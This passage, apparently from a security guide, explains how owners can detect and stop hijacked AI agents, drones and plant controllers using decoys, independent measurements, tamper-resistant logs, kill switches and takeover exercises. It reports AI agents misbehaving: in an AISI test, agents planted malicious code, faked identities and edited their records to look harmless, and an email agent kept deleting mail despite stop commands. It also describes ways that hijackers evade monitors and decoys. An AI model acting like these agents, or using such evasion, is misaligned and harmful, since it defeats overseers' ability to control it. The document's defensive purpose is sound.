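If each alarm takes five minutes to check, a day's alarms take 84 hours, which is a full day's work for more than ten people. Staff would probably stop checking them, like the weapon operators who ignored an alarm because it was always "red".

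Catching more of the hostile actions barely helps, because even a detector that caught all of them would give 10 real alarms among 1,010. The false alarm rate matters much more because almost all of the agents' actions are harmless. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless action in 11,000.

The owner can get closer to that by accepting more misses. Suppose a stricter setting catches 30% of hostile actions and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. It gives about 3 real alarms and 10 false ones a day, which one person can check. If detections are independent, the detector has a 97% chance of catching at least one of the ten hostile actions, which may be enough to reveal the hijack. But a hijacker who repeats the same inconspicuous action may escape detection every time, and a thief who needs only one large payment gives the detector only one chance.

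Some detectors built for AI agents fall far short of this standard. *AgentShield* (Rassul and Rashid, 2026) describes one called MELON, which reruns the agent's work with key data hidden and checks whether its actions change. MELON catches most attacks but has a false alarm rate of 9.28%. At that rate, an office that gave its agents 500 harmless tasks a day would get about 46 false alarms daily.

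Behavioural alarms are still useful for detecting large changes. If the office agent normally makes 30 payments a day, an alarm should sound when it makes 20 in a minute. A patient hijacker can avoid this alarm by making one extra payment a day.

### Decoys and where to put them

A decoy causes far fewer false alarms because harmless actions rarely touch it. The accounts office could put a fake bank login in a shared folder and ask the bank to report anyone who tries it. If the login causes one false alarm a month, staff can investigate every alarm properly.

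However, a decoy catches only an attacker who touches it. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) gives a formula for a simple case in which an attacker finds *m* real credentials and *k* decoys, can't tell them apart and picks one at random. The chance of picking a decoy is *k* ÷ (*m* + *k*), and the chance of detecting the attacker is that number multiplied by the chance that the alarm works. With three real passwords, the attacker picks a decoy 25% of the time if there is one decoy and 75% of the time if there are nine.

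An attacker who tries several passwords is more likely to try a decoy. With three real passwords and three decoys, two different passwords picked at random will include at least one decoy 80% of the time.

The formula doesn't apply to a hijacker who needs no new password. The office agent can already make payments, so a hijacker can steal money without opening the shared folder. The fake login helps detect a hijacker who seeks more authority, such as a higher payment limit. To detect the theft itself, the office needs an alarm on payments, such as one that sounds when the agent tries to pay an account outside the supplier register.

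### Experiments with people and AI agents

In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analysed an experiment on professional penetration testers. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) tested decoys on small AI models attacking a records service. Rassul and Rashid put decoys among an agent's own tools to detect when hidden instructions had hijacked it.

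| Test | Decoys | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferguson-Walter and colleagues, 60 people facing decoys | 50 fake computers among 50 real ones | All 60 people set off an alarm before reporting a break-in to a real computer | Not measured |
| Ghifiardi, 20 sessions with an AI attacker | A fake key where a real one had leaked | 19 of 20 sessions | Not measured in these sessions, but a harmless agent took the bait in another trial |
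| Rassul and Rashid, hijacks of two commercial models | Fake tools and credentials, plus a list of approved values | 117 of 129 successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini and 125 of 125 on GPT-5-mini | None in 485 harmless runs with GPT-4o-mini |

The result for human attackers is less impressive than it looks, because a routine scan would have set off an alarm. Half the computers on the network were fake, and sending any data to one of them counted as an alarm.

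Attempts to log in to a decoy are a stricter test. Of the 30 people whom the organisers hadn't warned about deception, 22 tried this at least once, compared with 11 of the 30 who knew there might be deception. But the decoys were convincing. They received 52% of the commands that named a target, about what random choice would produce. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real computers for fakes.

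Ghifiardi measured the decoy's effect separately from that of fixing the underlying flaw, an exposed key. With a real key exposed, the AI model stole the records in all 20 sessions. Once Ghifiardi removed the key, the model never succeeded, with or without a decoy in its place. The decoy did reveal who was attempting the thefts.

In two earlier sessions, Ghifiardi had left the real key exposed and put decoys elsewhere. The model ignored the decoys, used the real key and exported the records within six requests. Ghifiardi tried each setup only once, but the results suggest putting a decoy where an attacker has a reason to go. If someone once saved the bank administrator's password in a shared folder, the office should change the password and leave a fake one in the same file.

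Rassul and Rashid's test is the closest to a hijack of the office agent, but decoys raised only a minority of its alarms. On GPT-4o-mini, the fake tools raised 15 alarms, while checks against a list of approved values, such as known bank accounts, raised 120. These checks were also imperfect, because in a later test Llama 3.3 sometimes added spaces to an account number, which the program then failed to match.

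The perfect score on GPT-5-mini calls for some caution, because another part of the paper reports no successful attacks on that model in 512 runs. The true false-alarm rate could also be as high as 0.79%, even though there were no false alarms in 485 runs. At that rate, an office with 1,000 daily tasks would get nearly eight false alarms a day.

### Can an AI agent recognise a decoy?

A capable attacker may learn to spot decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an AI penetration tester that correctly identified open-source decoy systems 97% of the time when its instructions listed specific clues and 19% of the time when they didn't. Fake keys made from a template may have a telltale prefix or length. Tracebit, which sells decoys, says an AI can also quickly notice objects that don't fit their surroundings, such as a file nobody has opened for six months. Owners therefore need to copy the format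 of their real credentials and keep the decoys looking current.

Recognising one decoy doesn't always protect an AI attacker from the next. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested ARTEX, an AI attack program that criminals and spies have used. In five runs, ARTEX's report labelled one planted item a decoy but presented another planted secret as genuine. Rassul and Rashid told agents, as part of their attacks, that a fake tool was a trap and not to use it, but the agents still called fake tools 87 times.

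According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Plugs Gap in Cyber-Deception Guidance*, 90% of organisations prefer not to advertise their decoys, although there is some evidence that attackers become less confident when they know a company uses them. The experiment on penetration testers gives some support to both advertising decoys and keeping them secret. Testers who had been warned about decoys set off their first alarm after 12 minutes on average, against 21 minutes for the others, perhaps because they went looking for the deception. But fewer of them set off the more serious login alarm.

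Whatever else the owner announces, the decoys' locations should stay secret, even from the agent. If the office agent's instructions list the fake files so the agent can avoid them, anyone who hijacks it can avoid them too.

### When a harmless agent takes the bait

An agent that doesn't know about the decoys may touch one by accident. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes fake tools with names like "system_key_dump" and treats any call to one as certain proof of a hijack, since no legitimate request would require calling it. That is reasonable for a tool with such a suspicious name, but less reasonable for a decoy password that looks useful.

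In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a harmless agent had the correct key in its instructions but found the decoy key, tried to use that instead, and lost its access. The security blogger obormot warns in *Honeypots for AI Agents* that a well-behaved agent may also collect credential files while reading for background.

The office can reduce these false alarms by responding when an agent uses a decoy rather than when it opens the decoy's file. An agent that has to summarise a shared folder will open everything in it, including the fake login, but has no reason to try that login at the bank. The owner should also leave the decoys in place for a few weeks of ordinary work and count the false alarms before letting the decoys stop anything automatically.

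### Measurements from instruments the system can't write to

Some hijacks involve no decoy and no unusual command. A drone that receives forged satellite positions flies in the wrong place while its own data shows it on its normal route. At Natanz, Stuxnet's false readings hid the centrifuges' real condition from the operators. To detect these attacks, the owner has to measure what is physically happening without relying on the system's own data.

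Suppose a radar at the chemical works locates a drone to within 10 metres, and the drone's satellite receiver is normally accurate to within 5 metres. An alarm that sounds when the two positions differ by 30 metres would rarely be false. If an attacker shifts the reported position by 1 metre per second, the alarm will sound after roughly 30 seconds. The radar can catch such a slow shift because, unlike the drone's inertial sensors, it doesn't drift. A second satellite receiver on the drone would be a poor substitute for the radar, because the attacker could deceive both receivers with the same signal.

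At the end of each day, staff in the accounts office could compare the bank's statement with the invoices they have approved. They would then discover a payment to a stranger within a day, after a loss of at most $5,000. The staff should get the statement directly from the bank, because a hijacked agent could alter a copy that it downloaded for them.

An incident at AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, shows why outside measurements are useful and why a late alarm is harmful. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test in which AI agents with internet access took unauthorised action against real people and organisations, although no outsider had hijacked them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its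 earlier activity to look harmless.

AISI's security monitoring raised the alarm when it detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the test runs within an hour, but the agents' misconduct had begun three days earlier. AISI relied on general security monitoring at the time, rather than monitoring designed for the test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it has since added real-time monitoring of such tests.

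### Keep logs where the system can't alter them

After an alarm, the owner needs a trustworthy record of what the system did. If the office agent writes its own log, a hijacker can make it leave out a payment or invent an innocent reason for one. The bank, the mail server and the credential broker should instead record the agent's requests and send the records to a separate machine where the agent has no account.

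Ghifiardi made the logs in the decoy experiments harder to alter with a *hash chain*. Each entry includes a short code calculated from its contents and the previous entry's code. If someone alters the third entry, its code changes and no longer matches the one used in the fourth.

As Ghifiardi acknowledges, a hash chain alone doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log, because they can recalculate every code after making a change. They can also delete the last few entries and leave a valid, shorter chain. The owner can expose both tricks by copying the newest code to another machine every minute. A hijacker could then secretly change only the entries made since the last copy. The machine that receives the records should also raise an alarm if they stop arriving.

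### Why the agent's own account isn't enough

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they act, and a person or another AI model can read this text for signs of a hijack. But *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in AISI's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

A hijacked agent's written reasoning is no more trustworthy than its answers in an interview, since the attacker can include a cover story for both in the instructions. A mention of a strange emailed instruction in the reasoning is a good reason to investigate, but ordinary-looking reasoning is little evidence that the agent is safe.

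### What should happen automatically after an alarm

People may respond too slowly to an AI attacker. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) tested seven models in a cloud computing environment with ordinary decoys, which raise an alarm but don't block anything. The models reached at least one goal, such as protected data or greater privileges, in 70 of 71 runs, and within five minutes in 41 of those runs.

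A computer can cut off access much faster. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an attacking program with a valid key logged in to a decoy server. This triggered an alarm that suspended its access for 15 minutes, and the system refused the program's next request within 303 milliseconds of the start of the login. A legitimate program using the same service completed all 100 of its requests.

This kind of response suits a decoy with few false alarms. The behavioural detector with 1,009 alarms a day would go off every 86 seconds on average, so suspending all the agents for 15 minutes after each alarm would leave them almost no time to work. The detector's alarms should go to a person or trigger a milder response, such as holding a single payment for approval.

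A suspension that ends automatically limits the disruption from a false alarm, but it can also let a hijacker back in. If the hostile email is still in the office agent's memory after 15 minutes, the agent may resume the theft. The office could automatically restore the agent's permission to read files but keep payments suspended until someone has checked what happened.

Roh and colleagues tested a defence that diverts attackers instead of blocking them. An AI model read a web application's code, predicted its weak points and planned decoys. Once a visitor touched a decoy or attacked a predicted weak point, a separate program sent all of that visitor's later requests to an isolated copy of the application. Claude Opus 4.8 broke into the real application in 26 of 40 tasks without this defence and in 5 of 40 with it. ARTEX broke in on 15 of 20 tasks without the defence and on none with it,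 in a set of tasks that the researchers had not used to design the defence.

In about half of ARTEX's runs against the defence, its attack worked on the copy, which means the defence had diverted those attacks from the real application rather than stopped them. Anything the attacker sends before the first alarm still reaches the real application, so a hijacker who starts with the harmful action would succeed.

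The accounts office could similarly switch a suspect agent to a dummy payment system that records its requests without sending money. This would show where the hijacker wanted the money to go. Staff would need to know about the switch, because genuine suppliers would also go unpaid.

An automatic response lets anyone who can fake an alarm shut the agent down. Ghifiardi's system accepts alarms only from a verified sensor, checks a cryptographic signature and rejects any alarm more than 30 seconds old or already received. A stranger could still trigger a genuine alarm by emailing the office agent an instruction to try the fake bank login. But if the agent obeys, the stranger has taken it over, so suspending its payments is the right response even if the email was a prank.

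## Make sure the system can be stopped

An alarm limits the damage only if something then stops the system. A *kill switch* is any means of halting a system or removing its authority on demand. Some kill switches depend on the system they are supposed to stop, and an owner who hasn't checked may find this out in an emergency.

### An email agent that ignored "stop"

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, connected an OpenClaw agent to her inbox. She had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she agreed (her account is reproduced in Willison, 2026). This had worked well on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to make room. Her instruction to wait was lost in the process.

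The agent started deleting Yue's mail in bulk. She asked it at 6:00 pm what it was doing, told it to stop at 6:01 and again at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but it kept running commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini, the desktop computer that hosted it. According to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*, she later told the agent that it hadn't stopped until she "killed all the processes on the host".

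The evidence is Yue's own report and screenshots, which are also the basis for the AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1542* (2026). Nobody had hijacked the agent, but a hijacker could deliberately get the same result by telling an agent to ignore requests to stop.

The remedy worked because an operating system can end a program without the program having to do anything. But Yue had to be near the machine. If the office agent runs in a distant data centre, staff need a way to shut down its host without using the chat window.

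### What each kill switch depends on

The three questions for an independent control separate the common kinds of kill switch quite sharply:

| Kill switch | Needs the system's cooperation? | Needs the attacker's channel? | Needs data the attacker can forge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop message to the system | Yes | Usually | Yes, if staff rely on its reply that it has stopped |
| Cutting its power or network | No | No, if staff use a separate login or a physical switch | No |
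| Revoking its credentials at the bank, mail server and other services | No | No, if staff can reach those services without the agent's mailbox | No, if the services verify who is asking |
| Expiring authority, which lapses unless a trusted party renews it | No, if something outside the system enforces it | No | Yes, if renewal depends on the system's own reports |
| Separate termination unit, such as a device that cuts a drone's motors | No | No, if it acts alone or has its own radio | Yes, if it relies on satellite positions alone |

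When an agent is merely confused, a stop message is still worth trying first because it is quick and does little harm, but it should never be the only way to stop the agent.

Cutting the power stops whatever is running on one machine, but it doesn't stop another copy elsewhere, recall a payment the bank has accepted, or cancel a password the hijacker has copied. Cutting the network leaves the agent running, so it may carry on when someone reconnects it. Neither method is much use against a drone in flight, which carries its own battery and may be following a stored route.

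Revoking credentials cuts off every copy of the agent, wherever it runs, but only from the services that staff remember. If the office agent has logins for the bank, the mail server, the shared files and an old expenses system, and staff cancel three of them, the hijacker can still use the fourth. A credential broker makes this easier because staff can cut off the agent in one place, provided that the agent has no other credentials.

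The office should therefore revoke the agent's credentials and also switch off its host.

### How many actions fit into the delay

A hijacker can keep acting while the office notices the takeover, while someone decides what to do, and until the stop takes effect. The number of actions is the agent's speed multiplied by the sum of those delays. Suppose the office agent takes 20 actions a minute, such as sending emails, changing files or making payments:

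| Stage | Staff respond by hand | Actions | Automatic response | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 30 minutes | 600 | 1 minute, including the decision | 20 |
| Decision | 10 minutes | 200 | | |
| Credentials still valid | 15 minutes | 300 | 1 minute | 20 |
| Total | 55 minutes | 1,100 | 2 minutes | 40 |

The 15 minutes for credentials is the longest that an access token, a temporary credential with an expiry time, could keep working after staff revoke the agent's credentials. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time but not whether it has since been cancelled. Staff can prevent the agent from getting a new token, but the old one works until it expires. If the stop comes at a random point in the token's life, the average wait is seven and a half minutes.

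The faster response wouldn't save any money in this example, because the hijacker can reach the bank's daily limit within 30 seconds, before either response has finished. But it would prevent up to 1,060 other actions, such as deleting files or emailing customers. The owner could get a similar benefit by slowing the agent down. At two deletions a minute, a hijacker could delete only 110 files in 55 minutes, and the agent's normal work would rarely require faster deletion.

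Short-lived tokens also put more load on the service that issues them and make the agents more dependent on it. Fifty copies of the agent running all day need 4,800 new tokens a day if each token lasts 15 minutes, and 72,000 if each lasts one minute. If the service fails, agents with one-minute tokens all stop within a minute, so the owner has to keep it running at least as reliably as the agents themselves.

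The delay after a stop command can be physical too. Rockets carry a flight termination system, which is meant to destroy a rocket that leaves its planned path so that it can't reach people. On 20 April 2023, SpaceX's Starship veered off course during its first flight with its Super Heavy booster. The onboard safety system issued a destruct command, but the rocket broke up only after an "unexpected delay", according to an FAA letter quoted by MyRGV. *Termination shock* (O'Callaghan, 2023) puts the delay at about 40 seconds, citing SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, while Fortune (2023) puts it at nearly a minute.

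The system had detected the problem and sent the right command, but the rocket didn't break up promptly, which O'Callaghan describes as a rare failure. SpaceX has since upgraded the system. The FAA (2023) listed 63 corrective actions for the whole accident, including more analysis and testing of the system. An inspection drone that kept flying for 40 seconds after a stop command would cover 800 metres. A test of a kill switch should therefore run until the motors stop or the bank refuses a payment, because a message confirming that the command went out is weak evidence that the system has stopped.

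### Authority that lapses by itself

Every method that waits for a command fails unless somebody notices the takeover and acts. With *expiring authority*, the system loses its authority at a set time unless a trusted party renews it, so it stops if nobody does anything.

The safety of an expiring permission depends on who renews it and on what grounds. If a program renews the office agent's payment permission every minute as long as the agent reports that all is well, a hijacker can keep the permission indefinitely. The office could instead use two levels of permission. Each morning, a supervisor checks the bank's own statement and renews the agent's permission for the day. During the day, a separate service issues one-minute tokens and stops as soon as an alarm sounds or the daily permission runs out.

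The bank should use its own clock to decide when a permission has expired, because the hijacker may be able to change the agent's clock. Many drones get the time from navigation satellites, so an attacker who forges those signals might extend a permission by making the drone's clock fall behind. A simple timer on a separate circuit avoids this problem.

For the inspection drone, the works could fit a small unit that controls the power to the motors and has its own radio:

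1. Once a second, a ground station sends the unit a permit to keep flying. The permit carries a cryptographic signature and a number that rises by one each time.
2. The unit checks the signature, and accepts the permit only if its number is higher than the last one.
3. If three seconds pass without a valid new permit, the unit forces the drone to land.

Someone who has seized the main radio link can't forge a permit without the signing key, and the rising number makes recorded permits useless. If they jam the permits, the drone lands. At full speed, the drone could cover 60 metres in those three seconds, so it still needs a geofence.

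### Nuclear weapons that start locked

Many US nuclear weapons have coded locks, called permissive action links, that prevent the weapon from being armed until someone enters the code. Because authority is withheld from the beginning, nobody has to revoke it if a stranger takes the weapon.

The United States introduced these locks in the early 1960s, partly because it kept nuclear weapons on allied bases. At one German airfield, American inspectors found a loaded aircraft ready to take off, with a German pilot in the cockpit. The only visible American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a rifle, who would have had to recognise an unauthorised take-off and stop it within seconds. If the weapon had been locked, the pilot could not have used it even if the sentry had failed.

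The designers worried more about thieves bypassing the lock than guessing the code, so they buried later versions of the lock deep inside the weapon. Entering too many wrong codes or trying to bypass the lock will disable such a weapon until a factory rebuilds it. Much of the design is secret, so outsiders can't judge how well this would work against a skilled attacker.

For decades, the Navy didn't use these locks on its weapons at sea, because a submarine's weapons are hard to steal and the submarine may be unable to receive a code when it needs one. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and much of the crew. Withholding authority is practical only if the person who grants it can reach the system in time.

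This makes the approach suitable for actions an autonomous system rarely needs to take. The plant controller could be physically unable to vent a tank until a supervisor turns a key, but requiring a key for each of the hundreds of small valve movements it makes in a day would be impractical. The lock also gives no protection once someone has opened it. When US bombers stood on alert, crews took off with the weapons' own locks already open, but a further coded switch kept them from releasing the weapons. The venting valve likewise needs protection after a supervisor unlocks it, so it should lock again after one operation.

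### When the control link fails

*Lost-link behaviour* is what a remotely supervised system is programmed to do when its control link fails. A drone might hover, land or fly home. Because the owner doesn't have to send a command, this seems like an ideal kill switch for a drone whose radio link is under attack.

Ordinary lost-link behaviour mainly protects against a lost signal, which leaves a serious gap. A hijacker who sends the drone valid commands keeps the link alive and so does not trigger it. The permits described above close this gap because they come from the owner by a separate route.

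A control channel can also fail because the link is lost. On 2 August 2010, the US Navy lost contact with a Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes after it took off from a base in Maryland. AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* gives its maximum weight as 3,150 pounds, or about 1.4 tonnes. The helicopter was programmed to fly straight back and land. Instead, FlightGlobal reports, it flew 20 nautical miles (37 kilometres) in the wrong direction and entered the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman told CBS News that it was about 40 miles from the city (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*).

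The operators regained control after switching to another ground control station. The Navy blamed a software anomaly, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action contributed. Nobody had attacked the helicopter, but if an accidental flaw can keep the software from running its lost-link program, so can an attacker who controls the software. Switching stations might not have helped against a hijacker either, because the aircraft would have had to accept the second station's commands over the attacker's.

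Fern et al. cite the Fire Scout, along with a US stealth drone lost in the Middle East in 2011, as evidence that aircraft don't always follow their lost-link programs as crews expect. At the time they wrote, US civil airspace had no standard lost-link procedures, and operators worked out procedures with the FAA for each aircraft and mission. Air traffic controllers could therefore see two drones react differently to the same failure.

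An owner also has to decide how long the drone should wait for a lost radio link to return before it lands. Tanks and pipes can block the link for a moment, so a drone that lands after half a second without a signal might never finish an inspection. If it keeps flying at full speed for ten seconds, it will travel 200 metres, half the width of the site. It's better for the drone to brake and hover as soon as the link drops, then land if the link hasn't returned after 30 seconds.

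### When stopping is dangerous

Some systems are more dangerous stopped than running. A fixed-wing aircraft that loses its engine has to come down wherever it can glide to. A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, at first about 6% of its full output. For a reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat, that is 180 megawatts. Someone who switches off the cooling pumps along with everything else can therefore cause the accident they wanted to prevent. At the chemical works, a reaction that gives off heat may need stirring and cooling for hours after the controller stops adding ingredients.

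Even the office agent can stop at a bad moment. If it is moving files to a new folder and has deleted the originals before finishing the copies, switching it off could lose the files. Suspending its permission to delete files and make payments is safer than switching it off mid-task, and can be just as fast.

These systems need a fallback that does more than stop them. The owner has to identify a harmless state that the system can maintain for as long as people need to take over. A drone with four minutes of battery left can't maintain a hover for long enough, for example. The system also has to be able to reach that state from wherever a hijacker might have taken it. A plan to land on the site's helipad fails if the hijacker has already flown the drone too far away to get back.

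The fallback needs its own sensors, power and means of acting, for the same reasons that a plant's safety system does. One such system brought the Saudi refinery to a safe stop during the Triton attack. A reactor's fallback includes cooling that keeps working when the main control system is off. The drone's fallback could be a separate landing controller that uses a camera to find painted markers on empty ground, so that forged satellite signals can't steer the landing.

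A separate controller costs more than a switch and can also go wrong. For a small drone over open ground, cutting the motors may be the better choice, because a simple circuit can do it and the falling drone is unlikely to hurt anyone. A separate controller is easier to justify for a drone that flies over a tank of flammable gas, and if the owner can't afford one, the drone shouldn't fly there.

### The switch as a target

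Anyone who can trigger a kill switch can stop the system. Jamming a drone's radio link triggers its lost-link behaviour, the response programmed for when it loses contact, and getting a jammer is much easier than taking control of the drone. If the drone then flies home by satellite navigation, an attacker who also forges the satellite signals can influence where it lands. Landing at once is therefore safer than flying home when the owner suspects an attack, provided the ground below is clear.

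People can also trigger the switch by accident. The blog Christian Fighter Pilot cites a DOT&E report in which the wire of a Fire Scout operator's headset pressed the space bar and activated the self-destruct mechanism. A destructive stop should require a deliberate action, such as lifting a cover and turning a key.

The damage is far greater when one switch controls a whole fleet. In 2025, Ruter, the public transport company for the Oslo area, tested a bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong in a mine, where outside signals couldn't interfere. Ruter found that Yutong had remote access for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the controls for the battery and power supply. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus or make it unusable, though Ruter had no evidence that it had ever done so.

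Chinese-made solar inverters, which convert the current from solar panels for use in the grid, raise similar worries. Many connect to their manufacturer over the internet for updates and maintenance. If each home inverter supplies 5 kilowatts, someone who switched off 100,000 of them at once would remove 500 megawatts from the grid, about as much as a medium-sized power station supplies. Lithuania has passed a law to block Chinese manufacturers' remote access to larger solar, wind and battery sites.

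Manufacturers use this access to repair faults, and an owner who blocks updates may leave the equipment open to other attackers. Any company that can install new software on a bus, Chinese or not, can probably stop the bus, and so can a criminal who breaks into that company. The manufacturer's nationality affects who might order a shutdown, but an owner should care just as much about whether one order can reach every vehicle.

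Bus owners can receive updates without giving the manufacturer the ability to shut down their buses immediately. They can have updates delivered to their own server, test them on one bus and install them on the rest in groups over several days. Each bus should also reject any remote command to shut down while it is moving.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". A contract gives the government a remedy if a supplier misuses its access, but it doesn't stop a hacker who has taken over the supplier's computers. Stopping the hacker requires removing the supplier's access or putting a government-controlled check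 in front of it.

Preventing suppliers from shutting down agents themselves can delay a necessary stop, because a supplier may be the first to discover that someone has hijacked its model. If it has to wait two hours for approval to disable an agent that takes 20 actions a minute, the hijacker gets another 2,400 actions. The government could reduce this delay by agreeing in advance on what evidence would justify an immediate stop and by having someone on duty to order it.

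A company faces the same trade-off on a smaller scale. If two people had to approve stopping all fifty office agents, it would be harder for one disloyal employee to halt the business. But if finding the second person took five minutes, hijacked agents could take 5,000 more actions in that time. It would be better to let any supervisor suspend all the agents for an hour and require a second person to extend the suspension. The company would then lose an hour's work at a time to a malicious stop, and could check the log to see who had ordered it.

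### What Pentagon policy requires

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. It requires weapons to have clear procedures for trained operators to switch functions on and off. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing. The time limit resembles expiring authority, but a hijacker might be able to remove it if the weapon's own software enforces it.

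The directive applies the department's principle that AI must be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. It defines an *operator-supervised* weapon as one that operators can stop before unacceptable damage occurs, but it doesn't require constant supervision of every autonomous weapon. Some operator-supervised defensive weapons don't need the senior review required for other autonomous weapons.

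The directive covers hostile takeover. Its definition of failure includes cyberattacks, jamming and spoofing, and it requires protection against tampering in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. But it doesn't require the deactivation mechanism to be separate from the weapon's main computer or control link. A weapon with a well-labelled "deactivate" button could meet the requirement for clear procedures even if the button only sends a message that hijacked software can ignore. Testers would have to catch that flaw under the directive's broader requirements for cybersecurity and realistic trials.

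The directive doesn't cover unarmed systems, such as military surveillance drones, or cyber capabilities, such as AI agents that break into computers.

On 5 June 2026, the White House memorandum ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule. Anyone buying or testing a weapon should check whether a newer version has replaced the 2023 text.

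Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He warned that foreign adversaries might trigger incidents in hastily fielded systems, since one incident could lead an ally to restrict US access to its bases. This is a plausible motive for a hijack. The attacker would need control for only a few minutes, so a slow stop function would be of little use.

The department may not consistently follow the new text, whatever it requires. GAO found in an October report that military AI projects didn't always closely follow the department's own guidelines (NPR, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026).

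### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring a kill switch by name. It covers *high-risk* systems, which include AI used as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can interrupt them with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. The safe-state requirement rules out a button that simply cuts the power to a process that needs cooling.

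Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use or performance. Together, the two articles make a good case that the stop procedure should still work during a takeover, but the Act doesn't say so explicitly or require a separate channel. A maker could argue that a software button is enough if the system is well protected against hijacking. Yue's experience is a reason to reject that argument for any agent whose stop button only adds another message for the model to read.

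These rules don't cover many of the systems that most need a stop function. The Act exempts AI used exclusively for military purposes, and an agent that pays a company's invoices is probably not high-risk.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Owners should check which date applies to their system. Buyers can ask for an independent stop function in the contract before the duties apply.

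## Rehearse a takeover and restore the system

A kill switch that works in a demonstration may still fail when an attacker controls the system. The owner can check by running an exercise in which a test team starts with access to the control channel and does as much damage as the remaining controls allow.

In August 2026, CISA described an exercise at a US water utility that switched to this method partway through. The testers emailed malicious links, and three employees clicked them. Security staff isolated the three computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, according to eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* (2026). The utility's IT staff then ran the testers' program on a chosen computer so the exercise could continue from inside the network. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that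 the testers eventually gained full control of the network and reached every employee's cloud email. The utility would not have learned that this was possible if the exercise had ended when staff isolated the third computer.

### How to run the exercise

A referee who is neither a tester nor a defender should run the exercise. For the office agent, it could go like this:

1. The owner writes down the worst harm they think the testers can do, and which control should stop them.
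2. The referee sets up dummy targets, such as a payee account that the company itself owns and a file of invented customer records.
3. The testers take over the agent. They choose its actions directly instead of trying to persuade it by email, so the test still works if the model resists most attacks.
4. The referee starts a clock at the first hostile action. Staff know that the company holds these exercises, but not when.
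5. The testers begin quietly and become more conspicuous until somebody responds.
6. Staff stop the agent. The testers keep trying to use its access until every attempt fails.
7. Staff restore the agent, and the testers repeat their attack.

In a CISA exercise described by the security news site OODA Loop, the agency's testers first tried to avoid detection and then tried to provoke a response. The second phase shows how obvious an attack has to be before staff act.

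The testers should take over the drone through one channel per flight, such as the radio link, a simulated false position or the autopilot. If they used all three at once, the owner would struggle to tell which control had failed.

The owner should then compare the result with the written prediction. If the owner expected a loss of $5,000 and the testers also emailed themselves the customer file, the inventory of paths was missing that path.

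### Safety rules for live equipment

Testers who could cause real harm need limits that they can't remove. The company that owns the drone, the plant controller and the office agent might set these rules:

- The referee can halt the exercise without using anything the testers control, and tries this before the exercise starts.
- The plant's safety system and relief valves stay in full working order. The testers attack the tank's controller only while the tank is empty.
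- The drone flies slowly over empty ground, with a safety pilot who has a separate way to cut the motors.
- Payments go only to the company's dummy account.
- The testers record everything they do, and afterwards remove every account and file they created.
- Staff treat any alarm that doesn't match the testers' record as a real attack.

Responders can easily dismiss a real alarm during a test. On 27 June 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. Nobody had hijacked the agents in that evaluation, but they had obtained administrator credentials for the company's package store the day before.

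The rules should also cover private data. The testers at the water utility could have read anyone's mail, but reading a message planted for the test is enough to prove access.

### What simulation can replace

There are good reasons not to test on live equipment. A mistake at the chemical works could injure someone, each hostile test flight could wreck a drone, and stopping the office agent delays real payments. Skilled testers are also expensive.

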